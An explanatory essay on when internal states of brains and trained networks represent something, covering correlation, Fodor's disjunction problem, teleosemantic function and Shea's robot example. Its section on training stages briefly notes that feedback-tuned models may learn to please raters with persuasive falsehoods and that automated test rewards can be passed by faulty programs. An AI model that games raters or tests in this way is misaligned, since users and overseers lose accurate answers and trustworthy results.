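# When a learned signal represents something: conditions for content in brains and trained models

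## What does it mean for a signal to represent something, and why is correlation not enough?

A representation stands for something else, and can do so correctly or incorrectly. A road map stands for a town, and a belief that a shop closes at six stands for a supposed fact about the shop. Neuroscientists and psychologists apply the same idea to brain states, and computer scientists apply it to states of artificial networks. The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as the ink on a map, the firing rate of a neuron, or a pattern of numbers in a computer's memory. The content is what the vehicle is about, and it determines when the representation is correct. A map that puts a bridge a mile too far downstream is still about the bridge, but it misrepresents the bridge's location.

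Misrepresentation matters because researchers use it to explain failures. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of a rat looking for food. Cells in its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire according to the rat's location, and the rat uses them to find its way. If the cells for the wrong place fire, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Yet the same cells may fire in the same way, with the same effects on other cells, whether or not the rat is in the place they represent. It is odd that a pattern of firing can be correct or incorrect depending on something outside the brain, and philosophers want to know what determines when it is correct.

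Written words and other symbols get their content from the use people settle on for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction as examples. The thoughts of the people who settle on these uses cannot get their content in the same way, or the explanation would never end, so there must be some content that does not depend on an interpreter. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) described the task of explaining such content as completing the statement "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C may not use words such as "means", "refers" or "believes". Shea treats content as a separate question from consciousness, since much of the processing that keeps a person upright on a crowded pavement happens without awareness.

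Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another animal act. Two researchers could agree on everything that makes such a cell fire and still disagree about whether it represents the other animal's goal or only the movement.

### One word, several standards

An artificial neural network is a program that turns a list of input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into a list of output numbers, such as a score for each kind of animal. It is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. To set the weights, a training algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats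 this over many examples. Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text in this way. Nobody has to decide beforehand what a given unit will respond to. Landau and Keren (2026) write in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that when a network learns to classify images, its early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects.

Machine-learning researchers call almost any such activation a representation, meaning an internal encoding of the data. Landau and Keren do not object to this usage in engineering. Philosophers mean something stricter, and neuroscientists switch between the two senses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these uses of the word into three levels.

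At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, provided that the dependence is not spurious. For example, a hidden layer represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is.

Level 2 requires information that the system could use. The information must be relevant to the system's goals, be in a format that later stages could read, or both. Signals leaving the retina already contain the information that a cup is in view, but it is so entangled that later stages must reformat it before a simple readout can find the cup. Conversely, a rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in a readable format, even though texture doesn't help the rat find the way out. Researchers usually test format by checking whether a simple decoder, often one that only takes a weighted sum, can be trained to recover the property.

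At Level 3, the question is whether the system actually uses the state. When a person judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, many cells carry information about the direction of particular dots or clusters, but only some of those cells may contribute to the judgement. A Level 3 researcher uses the word "representation" only for the ones that do.

Baker and colleagues say that the levels are not a ranking and that good work is done at all of them. At a computational neuroscience conference in 2024, they informally polled visitors to their poster, asking at which level they think about representation and at which level they publish. Some put their thinking higher than their publishing, and nobody did the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result fits a familiar pattern in which an author measures a correlation and hopes that the reader will infer something more.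 Researchers can know that a state affects behaviour without knowing what it is about, so moving up the levels does not by itself establish what the state represents.

### Correlation as information

Correlation is nevertheless the natural place to start, because it satisfies Fodor's demand: one can define it without mentioning meaning at all. Let F be a state of a signal and G a condition in the world. In Shea's definition, the signal's being in state F carries correlational information about G when

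P(G|F) ≠ P(G),

that is, when the probability of G given F differs from the probability of G overall. Smoke at the windows raises the probability of a fire in the house, so it carries information about fire. A state that lowers the probability of G carries information about G as well. Mutual information is the corresponding average over all the states of both items: how much, in bits, learning the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other.

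The probabilities have to reflect something more lasting than a tally of past cases. Shea imagines a shade of green that marks a harmful bacterium on meat. Someone who falls ill after eating green meat might then avoid leaves of the same shade, which might happen to be poisonous. The person would be right only by luck, because the correlation holds for meat and for leaves for unrelated reasons. An organism can exploit only correlations that extend to new cases for a single underlying reason. Accidental matches are a practical worry in large networks. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and outside properties grows with model size.

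Even a lawful correlation is very easy to find, since a shift in probability from 0.50 to 0.51 satisfies the definition. The relation is also symmetric, so if F changes the probability of G, then G changes the probability of F. Fodor pointed out that one can learn about the weather from a barometer and about the barometer from the weather, though surely the weather does not represent the barometer. Still, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* found that nearly all uses of "representation" in neuroscience rely on correlation. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures how surprising a signal is and how closely it depends on its source, but not what it means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same distinction for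 minds and machines: a system can have high mutual information with some variable while none of its states represents that variable.

### Error and the disjunction problem

Correlation alone does not explain how a signal can be wrong. This is a serious gap, because many philosophers regard a capacity for error as essential to representation. Correlations can be strong or weak, but, in Fodor's words, "there is no sense to the notion of a miscorrelation". For example, fog from a fog machine carries less information about fire than smoke from a chimney does, but that does not make the fog wrong about fire.

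Baker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image. At first the wearer reaches to the left for things that are on the right, seemingly because their visual system misrepresents where things are. Measuring information can't reveal this error, because the visual system's statistical dependence on the scene is as strong as before, only rearranged.

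A stricter definition makes the problem worse. In his 1981 book, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that G only if the probability of G given the state is 1, under suitable background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that this rules out misinformation, because if a state indicates G, then G is the case.

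Fodor's disjunction problem is an argument that a signal's content cannot be whatever the signal correlates with best, with the exceptions counted as errors. Suppose that an animal has 100 encounters with other animals, 50 of them with dogs. A certain signal in its brain fires for 45 of the dogs. It also fires for the only 4 horses the animal meets in poor light, and for nothing else. A dog is present in half of all encounters but in 45 of the 49 where the signal fires, so P(dog|signal) is about 0.92. We would like to say that the signal represents dogs and that the 4 horses were false alarms.

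But the condition "dog or horse in poor light" holds on all 49 occasions, so its probability given the signal is 1. If a signal's content is the condition that correlates best with it, then this signal means "dog or horse in poor light", and its responses to horses were correct, not false alarms.

We can also redefine what the signal represents so that the 5 dogs it missed no longer count as errors. Suppose those 5 were all far away and the other 45 were near. The signal then matches the condition "nearby dog, or horse in poor light" with no misses or false alarms.

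| Candidate content | Share of all encounters | P(condition given signal) | P(signal given condition) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.56 bits |
| Dog, or horse in poor light | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.76 bits |
| Nearby dog, or horse in poor light | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 bit |

The top row gives the answer everyone wants, but it does not fit best on any measure. The problem is general, because anything that sets off a signal can be added to the list of things the signal means, and adding to the list never makes it less probable. In the chapter *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins argues that, on a crude causal theory, any reason to think a signal has misrepresented something is a better reason to think someone has misdescribed its content.

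Someone could fairly object that "nearby dog, or horse in poor light" is not a real category, and they may be right. But their objection relies on a further condition about which categories can be contents, and correlation cannot provide that condition.

### The causal chain and properties that occur together

When someone sees a dog, the dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, the retina sends signals to the brain, and eventually the signal we want to interpret fires. That signal correlates with every link in this chain. We would ordinarily say it represents the dog rather than the light or the retinal image, but correlation gives us no reason to choose the dog.

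If anything, correlation favours the nearer links in the causal chain. In the example, the 45 dogs and 4 horses presumably all cast a certain sort of image on the retina. If the signal fires when and only when such an image occurs, it correlates perfectly with the image, and a theory that identifies content with the best correlate will imply that the signal accurately represents the state of the retina. More generally, if an object affects a signal only through an image, the signal cannot carry more information about the object than about the image.

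Shea makes the same point about beliefs. Someone's belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that they have been thinking about food than that there is milk in the fridge, yet nobody supposes that the belief is about having thought of food. A weak correlation doesn't rule out representation either. An animal may do well to rely on a signal that only slightly raises the probability that a predator is present, because missing a predator could be fatal.

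Other candidates are at the same point in the chain, since the dog is also a furry thing and a medium-sized physical object. Similarly, as Baker and colleagues observe, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of surface texture. If two properties always occur together in an animal's surroundings, every figure in the table above would be the same for both, and more data of the same kind would not show which one the signal represents.

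Some philosophers think this last difficulty matters little. *Situated Neural Representations* argues that basic neural signals need not have contents as exact as those of sentences. If "fly", "food" and "small dark moving entity" pick out the same things wherever a given animal lives, it does not matter which label a theorist chooses. Shea partly agrees. He discusses a toy robot that drives along a line to its charging point, and accepts that there may be no fact about whether one of its components represents the charger's location or the location of a place worth reaching. A theory of content should be only as precise as explanations of success and failure require.

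That seems right for properties that always occur together. It doesn't solve the problem of the horses, because on 4 of the 49 occasions when the signal fires, there is a dog-like retinal image but no dog. Those are exactly the occasions on which we want to say that the animal made a mistake.

### Attempts to repair the theory from within

Defenders of causal theories have tried to separate the causes that fix content from those that do not. One suggestion is to count only what sets off the signal in normal conditions. Horses do not set it off in good light and at close range, so the signal means "dog". But the retinal image sets it off in good light too, so the suggestion does not explain why the signal represents the dog rather than another link in the causal chain. It is also unclear why the content should be "dog" instead of "dog in good light". Fodor adds that even if the signal means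 "dog" when the light is good, we still need a reason why it should mean the same thing when the light is bad. Unless it does, the signal is not in error when a horse sets it off in poor light.

Fodor later proposed a different test, based on how the causal links depend on each other. Horses in poor light set off the signal only because they look like dogs. If dogs didn't set it off, horses wouldn't either. But dogs would still set it off if the animal learned to tell them from horses. The link to horses depends on the link to dogs, but not the reverse, so the signal means "dog".

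Cummins replies that the link between dogs and the signal can be broken in more than one way. Suppose, to adapt his example of mice and shrews, that dogs stop setting off the signal because a disease changes how they look. Horses in poor light still look the way dogs used to, so they still set it off, and in this case the link to horses does not depend on the link to dogs. To get the result the definition needs, one must imagine breaking the link to dogs at one point in the chain and the link to horses at another. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against a definition so carefully qualified, but he doubts that it still explains why the signal means what it does.

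Dretske proposed in 1981 that what a signal correlates with during learning fixes its content. Suppose a teacher makes sure that only dogs are around while an animal develops the signal. The signal then represents dogs, and it is in error if anything else sets it off after learning. Fodor doubted that learning has such a definite end, but the main objection is that a horse in poor light would also have set off the signal if one had appeared during learning. Dretske's theory counts such possible cases, so the
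 signal was correlated with "dog or horse in poor light" from the start.

Adding that the teacher would have corrected the animal might help, but it makes the signal's content depend on what the teacher wants the signal to mean. The teacher's desires themselves have content, which is what a theory of content is supposed to explain.

Fodor's comparison of a thermometer with a coin suggests that representation requires a purpose as well as correlation. The height of a thermometer's mercury varies with air temperature, and if the tube has a fault, the reading is wrong. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket also varies with air temperature, and with the person's body temperature. But nobody thinks the coin gets the air temperature wrong when the person has a fever, because the coin, unlike the thermometer, is not for measuring temperature. Fodor concluded that judgements about error are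 secure only when the thing being judged has a purpose.

Baker and colleagues make a similar argument from neuroscience. Part of the human brain responds strongly to faces, and people sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If the response were the same in both cases, then by correlation alone this brain area would represent "face or outlet" and would do so without error. If its task is to identify other people, however, the response to the outlet is a mistake. In their Level 2 example, though, the researcher supplies the task, just as the thermometer's makers supplied its purpose. A brain has no makers, so if its signals can be wrong whether or not anybody is studying them, they must get their tasks in some other way.

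## How can learning give a signal something to get right or wrong?

Accounts of how brain signals can be right or wrong usually appeal to the past instead of a maker's intentions. If an animal does something now because it worked before, then what worked before sets a standard that its behaviour today can fail to meet. Nobody has to intend this standard, and it stays the same if the animal's behaviour later gets worse. Theories on which content depends on functions, usually ones that come from selection or learning, are called teleosemantic.

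### Dretske's recruitment account

In 1981 Dretske used learning to determine what a signal correlates with, but this failed in the case of the horses in poor light. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he proposed instead that learning makes the signal control behavior. Shea, whose own theory builds on this one, illustrates it with an animal that reaches for a peanut, which is on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The animal has an internal state, L, that usually occurs when the peanut is on the left. At first, L only indicates where the peanut is, as smoke indicates fire. It has no particular effect on what the animal does, and it is not an error if L occurs when the peanut is on the right.

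As the animal begins to learn, it sometimes happens to reach left while L is present. It usually gets the peanut when it does, and the reward strengthens the connection between L and reaching left. The connection grows because L indicates that the peanut is on the left. If L had occurred at random, reaching left in response to it would have got the peanut no more often than reaching right. Dretske calls the correlation between L and the peanut's position a "structuring cause" of the later behaviour. It explains why L now leads to a leftward reach instead of some other movement, but not what causes L on a particular occasion.

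Once L controls the reach for this reason, it has acquired the function of indicating that the peanut is on the left. From then on, if L occurs while the peanut is on the right, the animal reaches left and gets nothing, and L has misrepresented where the peanut is.

A lot depends on the word "because" here, and a small model of learning shows what it amounts to. Let t be 1 when the peanut is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. Let s be 1 when L is present and −1 when it is absent. The animal's tendency to reach left is y = ws, where w is the strength of the connection and starts at 0. After each trial, w changes by

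η(t − y)s,

where η is a small positive number. If s matches t on a fraction p of the trials, the average change in w is

η[(2p − 1) − w].

With p = 0.9, w climbs to about 0.8, and an animal that chooses by the sign of y picks the correct side nine times in ten. With p = 0.5, w hovers around 0 and L never gains control of the reach. With p = 0.1, w settles near −0.8, so L comes to produce a rightward reach. All three cases use the same learning rule and differ only in the correlation.

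Shea broadens this idea. Dretske accepted that natural selection can also give a state the function of indicating something, but he denied that what the state indicates then explains what the animal does. Shea thinks this denial was a mistake and includes natural selection alongside conditioning. His version also covers systems in which many signals interact, and it does not require the correlation to exist before learning begins.

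Recruitment does not solve one of the earlier problems. L indicates a certain pattern of light on the animal's retina as well as the peanut, and both correlations held throughout learning. So we know that L can be wrong, but not yet whether it would be wrong about the peanut or the retina. Shea addresses this by requiring that the correlation that determines what L represents explain success without relying on a further correlation. To apply that requirement, we first need to know what success is.

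### What makes an outcome a task

Shea looks for success in the behaviour of the whole system. Let F be an outcome that a system S produces, such as a movement or one of its consequences. These are his definitions, shortened and partly reworded:

- F is a **robust outcome function** of S if various inputs lead S to produce F, and S does so under various external conditions that matter to the outcome.
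- F is a **stabilized function** of S if producing F has systematically contributed to the evolutionary success of systems like S, or, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F, or, where S is an organism, to S's survival.
- F is a **task function** of S if F is a robust outcome function and, in addition, is either a stabilized function or something that a person designed S to produce.

Suppose a child claps, a parent smiles, and the child then claps more. Over time, the child also learns when clapping works and when it doesn't, such as at dinner. The function of the clapping is to make the parent smile, because the smiles explain why the child now claps. This outcome is robust if the child can produce it in the kitchen or the garden, with the parent close by or across the room. The function doesn't depend on how clapping evolved. A perfectly executed clap fails if it annoys the parent,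 and if the child clapped because an internal signal wrongly registered that dinner was over, we can begin to attribute the failure to the signal.

The definition requires robustness so that representation can explain something a step-by-step causal description would miss. When someone fires a rifle, each movement of the trigger matches a movement of the firing pin and then a shot, and describing those steps leaves nothing out. But a squirrel raiding a bird feeder gets to the nuts from many starting points, in wind, and after losing its balance, and an account of each muscle movement would miss what these episodes have in common. Reaching an outcome reliably is not enough to make it robust. A ball that shakes itself constantly will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere, but it shakes the same way whatever is happening around it, so Shea does not count reaching the bottom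 as a robust outcome function.

Shea's list of three stabilizing processes looks untidy, but it excludes cases that a broader definition of function would let in. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever consequence of the thing explains why it is there. On that definition, a leaking hose that poisons everyone who comes to repair it has the function of emitting gas. Shea also requires the contribution to survival or reproduction to be direct. When a monkey reaches for a grape, the arm movement and the grape both help to keep the monkey alive, but the arm movement helps only by getting the grape, so its contribution is indirect.

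In the clapping example, the parent's smiles stabilize the clapping, and they would have done so just as well if the parent had smiled by reflex. The example therefore doesn't presuppose meaning, even though parents smile for reasons and reasons have content. The proposal that a signal means whatever a teacher would correct it towards failed against the objection that it did presuppose meaning. Functions that come from design depend on what the designer intended, so Shea sets them aside when he explains where content comes from in the first place.

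A more awkward consequence is that learned functions need not benefit anyone. Experimenters can teach a rat to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its own brain. The rat gets no food or safety from this, yet the stimulation is a task function of its behaviour. Shea accepts such cases as marginal. They are in tension with his remark elsewhere that a historical notion of function keeps success connected with benefit. For learning, at least, success only tends to bring benefit, and the definition requires feedback rather than benefit.

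### Past success or future benefit?

Alternatively, an outcome could count as a success if it is likely to benefit the system in the future. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has proposed a theory like this, in which functions are contributions to future reproduction. He was responding partly to theories that tie function to the individual's survival, which have trouble with cases such as male spiders that mate although the female will then eat them. The evolutionary part of Shea's definition already covers the spiders, and he has two objections to defining success by future benefit.

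One problem for forward-looking theories is that almost anything an organism does would help it in some circumstances. The cartoon character Mr Magoo, for example, repeatedly escapes danger by lucky accident, and a forward-looking theory needs a way to stop such accidents from creating functions. It could consider only the relevant circumstances, but the obvious candidates are those in which the organism evolved or learned, and choosing them makes functions depend on history again.

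His other objection seems to me the stronger, so it is worth stating exactly: a benefit that has not happened yet cannot cause anything.

The child claps today because clapping pleased the parent yesterday, not because it will please the parent tomorrow. Functions can therefore help explain behaviour only if they are facts about what has already happened.

### The swamp duplicate

Theories that base content on history face a well-known objection. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and, by chance, produced an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate would walk and talk like the original, but it would have no past. On a purely historical theory, its internal states would have no functions and therefore no content. Many people find this absurd, since if the original ducks because she represents a branch, surely the duplicate does too.

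Shea accepts the consequence for the simple systems his theory covers, and argues that it is the right one. Suppose that two machines form by accident. Catcher reaches for moving objects and catches them. Misser reaches slightly to one side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand, just as reliably and from just as many starting positions. If robustness were enough for success, Misser would succeed every time it missed. If a further accident turned Catcher into a machine like Misser, the altered machine would not be making mistakes either, because it would have a new aim and be meeting it. Shea wants to allow that a guided missile could misrepresent its own position and so reliably land a kilometre north of its target, but a theory based only on present dispositions would rule this out.

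So at the moment of its creation, Catcher has no successes or failures for content to explain. Once it has caught a few objects and feedback has tuned its reach, catching becomes a task function, and an accident that makes it miss is a fault. A theory that relies on evolution alone, by contrast, has to deny content to a swamp creature even after a long life of learning. Shea allows that a duplicate person's beliefs and conscious states may have content from the start, because his theory concerns simpler kinds of processing.

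He concedes that part of this reply appeals to intuition. He also argues that robustness, stabilization and a suitable internal mechanism tend to occur together in nature because selection and learning make useful outcomes more robust by building mechanisms that exploit relations to the world. A scientist who finds such a system can infer a good deal about it. The new duplicate has no history of selection or learning, so it falls outside this pattern.

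This is a good reason to have a category that includes history, but the result is still somewhat odd. Catcher's first catch and its hundredth might have exactly the same internal causes, yet only the hundredth would involve representation. That is hard to accept if content is supposed to be another cause inside the machine, but easier if content is supposed to explain why the machine's behaviour suits its surroundings, since that depends on more than what is inside it.

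### Is training a network the right kind of history?

The learning part of the definition does not require a biological system, and Shea applies it to a small artificial network called ALCOVE, which categorizes objects by features such as brightness and size. Suppose its trainers have it sort objects into box A or box B. Training replaces connection weights that tend to produce wrong answers and preserves those that produce right ones. Putting category A objects into box A is then a task function of the trained network.

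The learning rule in the peanut example is in fact the rule that many training algorithms use, cut down to a single weight. A real network has earlier weights too. Suppose that s is a weighted sum of inputs, in which an input x has the weight v. The same error then changes v by

η(t − y)wx.

Once w differs from 0, each correction also changes what s responds to, generally making s a better guide to t. The correlation and its use develop together, a possibility that Shea allows and Dretske's original account does not. The explanation Dretske wanted still holds step by step, since whatever correlation exists at each step helps to explain why training strengthens the connection further.

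Shea's definition of a stabilized function can accommodate gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. Gradient descent adjusts them in response to errors, so a network may never have given the right answer to an example before training pushes it towards that answer. The definition requires past outcomes to explain the present disposition, but it counts learning from outcomes close to F and from the bad results of failing to produce F.

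Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training a language model selects among its internal states. There are far more possible descriptions than situations to describe, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorizes sentences. Training therefore favours internal states because they carry information about whatever lies behind the text, which makes it another case of recruitment, on a vast scale. "Selection" is a slightly loose word for a process that adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among rivals, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since learning is enough for Shea's definition.

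Networks also provide a practical version of the swamp duplicate. A developer can copy a trained network's weights to another computer, and the copy inherits the network's history because what the weights did in training explains why the copy has them. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, the resulting network would behave identically but have no learned functions.

The feedback a network received matters more than what the network is connected to. In SayCan, a robotics project that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carries them out. The developers did not retrain the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's successes did not shape the model's internal states and cannot have given them functions. Later systems, such as RT-2, do train a combined network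 on robotic actions, and by the same argument that training could give the network's internal states functions.

### What each stage of training could stabilize

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that task functions ought to be easier to specify for trained models than for animals, because developers write down the quantity that training optimizes. But a modern language model is trained in a series of stages with different feedback at each, so developers write down several quantities, which makes its task function harder to specify.

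In **pretraining**, the model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its error is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.2 gives an error of 1.61, and 0.5 gives 0.69. Training reduces this error by raising the probability of the actual next token. The outcome this most plainly stabilizes is giving high probability to the token that comes next. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and ask whether it also has ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, that it performs by predicting tokens. They acknowledge that whether pretraining can supply ultimate functions is controversial.

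**Fine-tuning** continues training on a narrower set of examples. Harding describes a case in which developers fine-tune BERT, an early language model, to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical. Harding asks us to suppose that the model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher suggests it took "waltzes" for a verb. The tuning stabilized sorting sentences by grammaticality, and the rejection is a failure by that standard. It would not have been a failure of that kind before tuning, when the model did not have this task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. It could stabilize carrying out a request, or only producing the sort of text that usually follows one.

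**Reinforcement learning** rewards the model's own outputs. With human feedback, developers have the model answer each prompt several times and ask people to rank the answers. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers often instruct the raters to prefer truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model tuned in this way has the function of producing factually correct statements, and that it misrepresents when it produces false ones.

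The example of the clapping child raises a problem for this conclusion. The child's function was to make the parent smile, and by the same reasoning the model's function might be to please raters, or to get a high score from the reward model. A persuasive falsehood that fooled the raters would have been rewarded like any other answer. Truth can count as the stabilized outcome only where it systematically explains why some answers were rewarded over others, which is plausible for simple arithmetic but doubtful for claims that the raters could not check. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly allow for this by limiting their conclusion to domains in which the tuning emphasized accuracy. Developers can also reward a model automatically, for example when a program it wrote passes a set of tests. This removes the rater's opinion, but the outcome it stabilizes is passing the tests, which a faulty program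 can sometimes do.

**Learning from the prompt**, or in-context learning, is the hardest case. If a user lists some colour words with the numerical codes that computer screens use for them, then adds a new colour word, the model will supply a suitable code without any change to its weights. Harding thinks it is unclear whether this should count as a stabilizing process. Coelho Mollo and Millière count it as real learning, because some research has found that processing the examples has the same effect as a brief round of gradient descent. They accept that any function this learning creates disappears with the prompt.

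Shea accepts learning from a single episode, so brevity does not rule out learning from examples in a prompt. A better reason for doubt is that the user supplied the examples, and none of the model's own outputs has yet had consequences that explain what it does next. Shea says that when people pick up a behaviour just by watching others, feedback-based learning has not stabilized it, though some other process may have. Learning from examples in a prompt looks like this sort of imitation. A conversation in which the model tries an answer, the user corrects it and the model tries again is closer to what the definition requires.

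Prompted behaviour can also inherit a function. An infant that learns to recognize a new face may get no feedback on that face, but evolution gave its learning mechanism the function of tracking people by their faces, so the new response has the function of tracking this person. Pretraining might likewise have given the model a general capacity to learn tasks from examples. But Shea warns that a very general learning mechanism passes on only a very general function. If pretraining stabilized nothing more specific than continuing patterns, the model's answer about the colour inherits only the function of continuing the pattern.

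Harding adds that selection also operates on whole populations of models, since unsuccessful ones soon fall out of use. A finished chatbot may therefore have functions from several sources, and these can conflict. Suppose it repeats a popular misconception. Pretraining may have stabilized this response because such texts usually continue that way, while later tuning stabilized correcting the misconception. Shea's theory allows an output to succeed by one standard and fail by another, and he gives similar examples from animals. But then "the model got it wrong" is incomplete unless we specify which part of the model's training determines the standard.

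### Does the account assume what it should explain?

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* objects to teleosemantics as a whole. It grants that such theories may explain which content a state has once a system uses its states to guide behaviour, but asks how any system first came to use states this way. It argues that selection and learning confer content only on states whose downstream use is already organized in the right way. Every theory leaves something unexplained, but the paper argues that this organization is part of what a theory of representation has to explain. It makes the same objection to Shea, who requires a suitable internal architecture, and to Dretske, who needs a learner whose causal organization is already in place.

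In the peanut model, w is 0 before learning, so L has no effect on the animal's reach. The description mentions only a state, a connection whose strength can change, and an outcome that changes it, and none of these has to represent anything. After learning, L controls the reach because of what it correlates with, and on Dretske's account it now represents the peanut's position. The account requires L to be "used" only in the sense that L comes to cause certain movements. Someone still has to explain where modifiable connections and rewards came from, but evolutionary biology or the history of engineering can do that without mentioning content.

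The paper anticipates an answer of this kind and replies that a physical description does not explain why the states count as representations. But Shea's explanation is that they count because their relations to the world explain how the system succeeds at something that its history made count as a success. A critic may think these conditions are too weak for representation, but that is no longer a charge of circularity.

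The paper sets a stricter condition than Shea does. For the kind of representation it describes, an error must be a failure that the system's own organization recognizes, not merely a mismatch that an observer notices. The paper questions whether language models have clearly reached this stage, citing studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse once a task no longer matched familiar associations. Those results concern older models, and poor performance is compatible with having a function, since hearts and thermometers can also work badly. More importantly, the paper leaves out the kind of error that functions were meant to supply, which neither the system nor an observer has to recognize. When L occurs and the peanut is on the right, the animal has failed at a task set by its own past, even if neither the animal nor anyone else ever finds out.

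## What makes a correlation explain success directly?

The peanut example left open whether the internal state L represents the peanut's position or a pattern of light on the retina. Shea chooses between them by asking how directly each correlation explains the animal's success. L's correlation with the peanut being on the left explains why reaching left in response to L gets the peanut. Its correlation with the pattern of light explains this only once we add that the pattern usually comes from a peanut on the left. So L represents the peanut's position.

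This is enough for one signal and one movement, but most systems have many internal signals, some of them far from both the senses and the muscles. Shea develops the idea for such systems using the toy robot that drives along a line to its charging point.

### The robot and its four registers

The robot runs along a straight line on a workbench, and there is a power source at one point on the line. Inside the robot are four registers, components whose activity can be higher or lower:

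- **r** rises with the robot's position, measured from one end of the line.
- **t** changes at random from time to time until the robot happens to recharge. Recharging then fixes t at its current level.
- **δ** is the difference t − r.
- **a** depends on δ and sets the speed and direction of the wheels.

Suppose the power source is at 70 cm, the robot starts at 30 cm, and the registers use the same scale. Then r is 30, t is 70 and δ is 40. If a is half of δ, the robot sets off at 20 cm a second and slows down as δ shrinks, until it stops at the power source. If someone pushes it to 90 cm, δ becomes −20 and the robot rolls back.

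The robot reaches the power source from many starting points, and it does so because recharging there fixed t. Reaching the power source is therefore a task function, although Shea admits that the robot is not very robust.

Now suppose a fault adds 20 to r. The robot stops when r reaches 70, at 50 cm, and its battery runs down. The natural explanation is that r misrepresented the robot's position. δ was also wrong, because it was 0 with 20 cm still to go, even though the subtraction was correct. This explanation assumes that r represents position, but r also correlates with the activity of the robot's sensor and, if a lamp stands at one end of the bench, with the light level.

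### From correlation to content

Shea starts with the correlations that a system could exploit. Suppose that an item x can be in state F and an item y can be in state G. Then x's being in F carries **exploitable correlational information** about y's being in G if and only if there are regions D and D′ such that, for x in D and y in D′, one of the following holds for a single underlying reason:

- P(Gy|Fx) > P(Gy)
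- P(Gy|Fx) < P(Gy)

A region can be a stretch of space and time or any other collection, such as one person during adolescence. A teenager's expression may predict what she will do next even if the same expression didn't predict that when she was six. The correlation has to hold for the same reason throughout the region, a condition that the shade of green on meat and leaves did not meet. It also has to be strong enough, in the region where the system learned or evolved, to help explain why the behaviour became established.

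A correlation that holds for a single reason can extend to new values. Someone who has counted the rings of a few trees can conclude that a tree with 42 rings is 42 years old, even if they have never seen 42 rings before, because the same growth process produces the rings in every tree. Likewise, r can represent a position of 53 cm even if the robot was never there while it was learning.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel objected that a mere change in probability is too weak a notion for this purpose. Shea agreed that it is weak but declined to strengthen it, because his restrictions come from what the correlation has to explain. It has to explain how the system performs its task functions, which covers both how the outcome became stabilized and how the system produces it robustly. For the robot, that means explaining how recharging fixed t and how the registers bring the robot to the power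 source from wherever it starts.

**Unmediated explanatory information**, or UE information, is the exploitable correlational information that plays an unmediated role in explaining how a system performs its task functions. The explanation works by showing that the system's components carry out an algorithm. Suppose a component R correlates with a condition C. The correlation's role is mediated if the explanation also needs a correlation between C and some further condition C′, and unmediated otherwise.

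If R carries UE information about C, then R represents C. Shea offers this condition as sufficient but not necessary, because he thinks some signals get their content from a structural correspondence, as the parts of a map do.

The explanations in these definitions are causal. On Shea's account, the causes determine whether a description in terms of content is correct. A theorist could instead say that a signal represents whatever makes the best sense of the system's behaviour when we describe it in terms of representations. Shea avoids this because it ties what content is too closely to what content explains, and he expects it to leave content much less determinate.

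Some readers think this sufficient condition must be wrong because it is so easy to meet. The neuroscientist John Krakauer argued that real representation requires something like an internal model that a system can use when it is not responding to its surroundings, which the robot lacks. Shea replied that the robot's registers do represent, even if describing their content adds little to our understanding of such a simple machine. Similarly, he says, natural selection is acting on the moths in a dark forest even if we can explain the number of dark ones just by saying that birds eat the pale ones.

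The condition excludes some capable systems. A frog with its brain destroyed can still wipe an irritant off many parts of its body, using a different limb if necessary. If it does this through a collection of separate reflexes, it produces a robust outcome without computing over signals that stand for anything. Watching the frog can't show whether it works this way, so physiologists would have to investigate the mechanism.

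### Position, light and the sensor

r has several correlations, one of which is with the robot's position. If we combine this with the correlations of t with the location of the power source, δ with the distance between the two, and a with the robot's velocity, we can see why the robot ends up at the power source.

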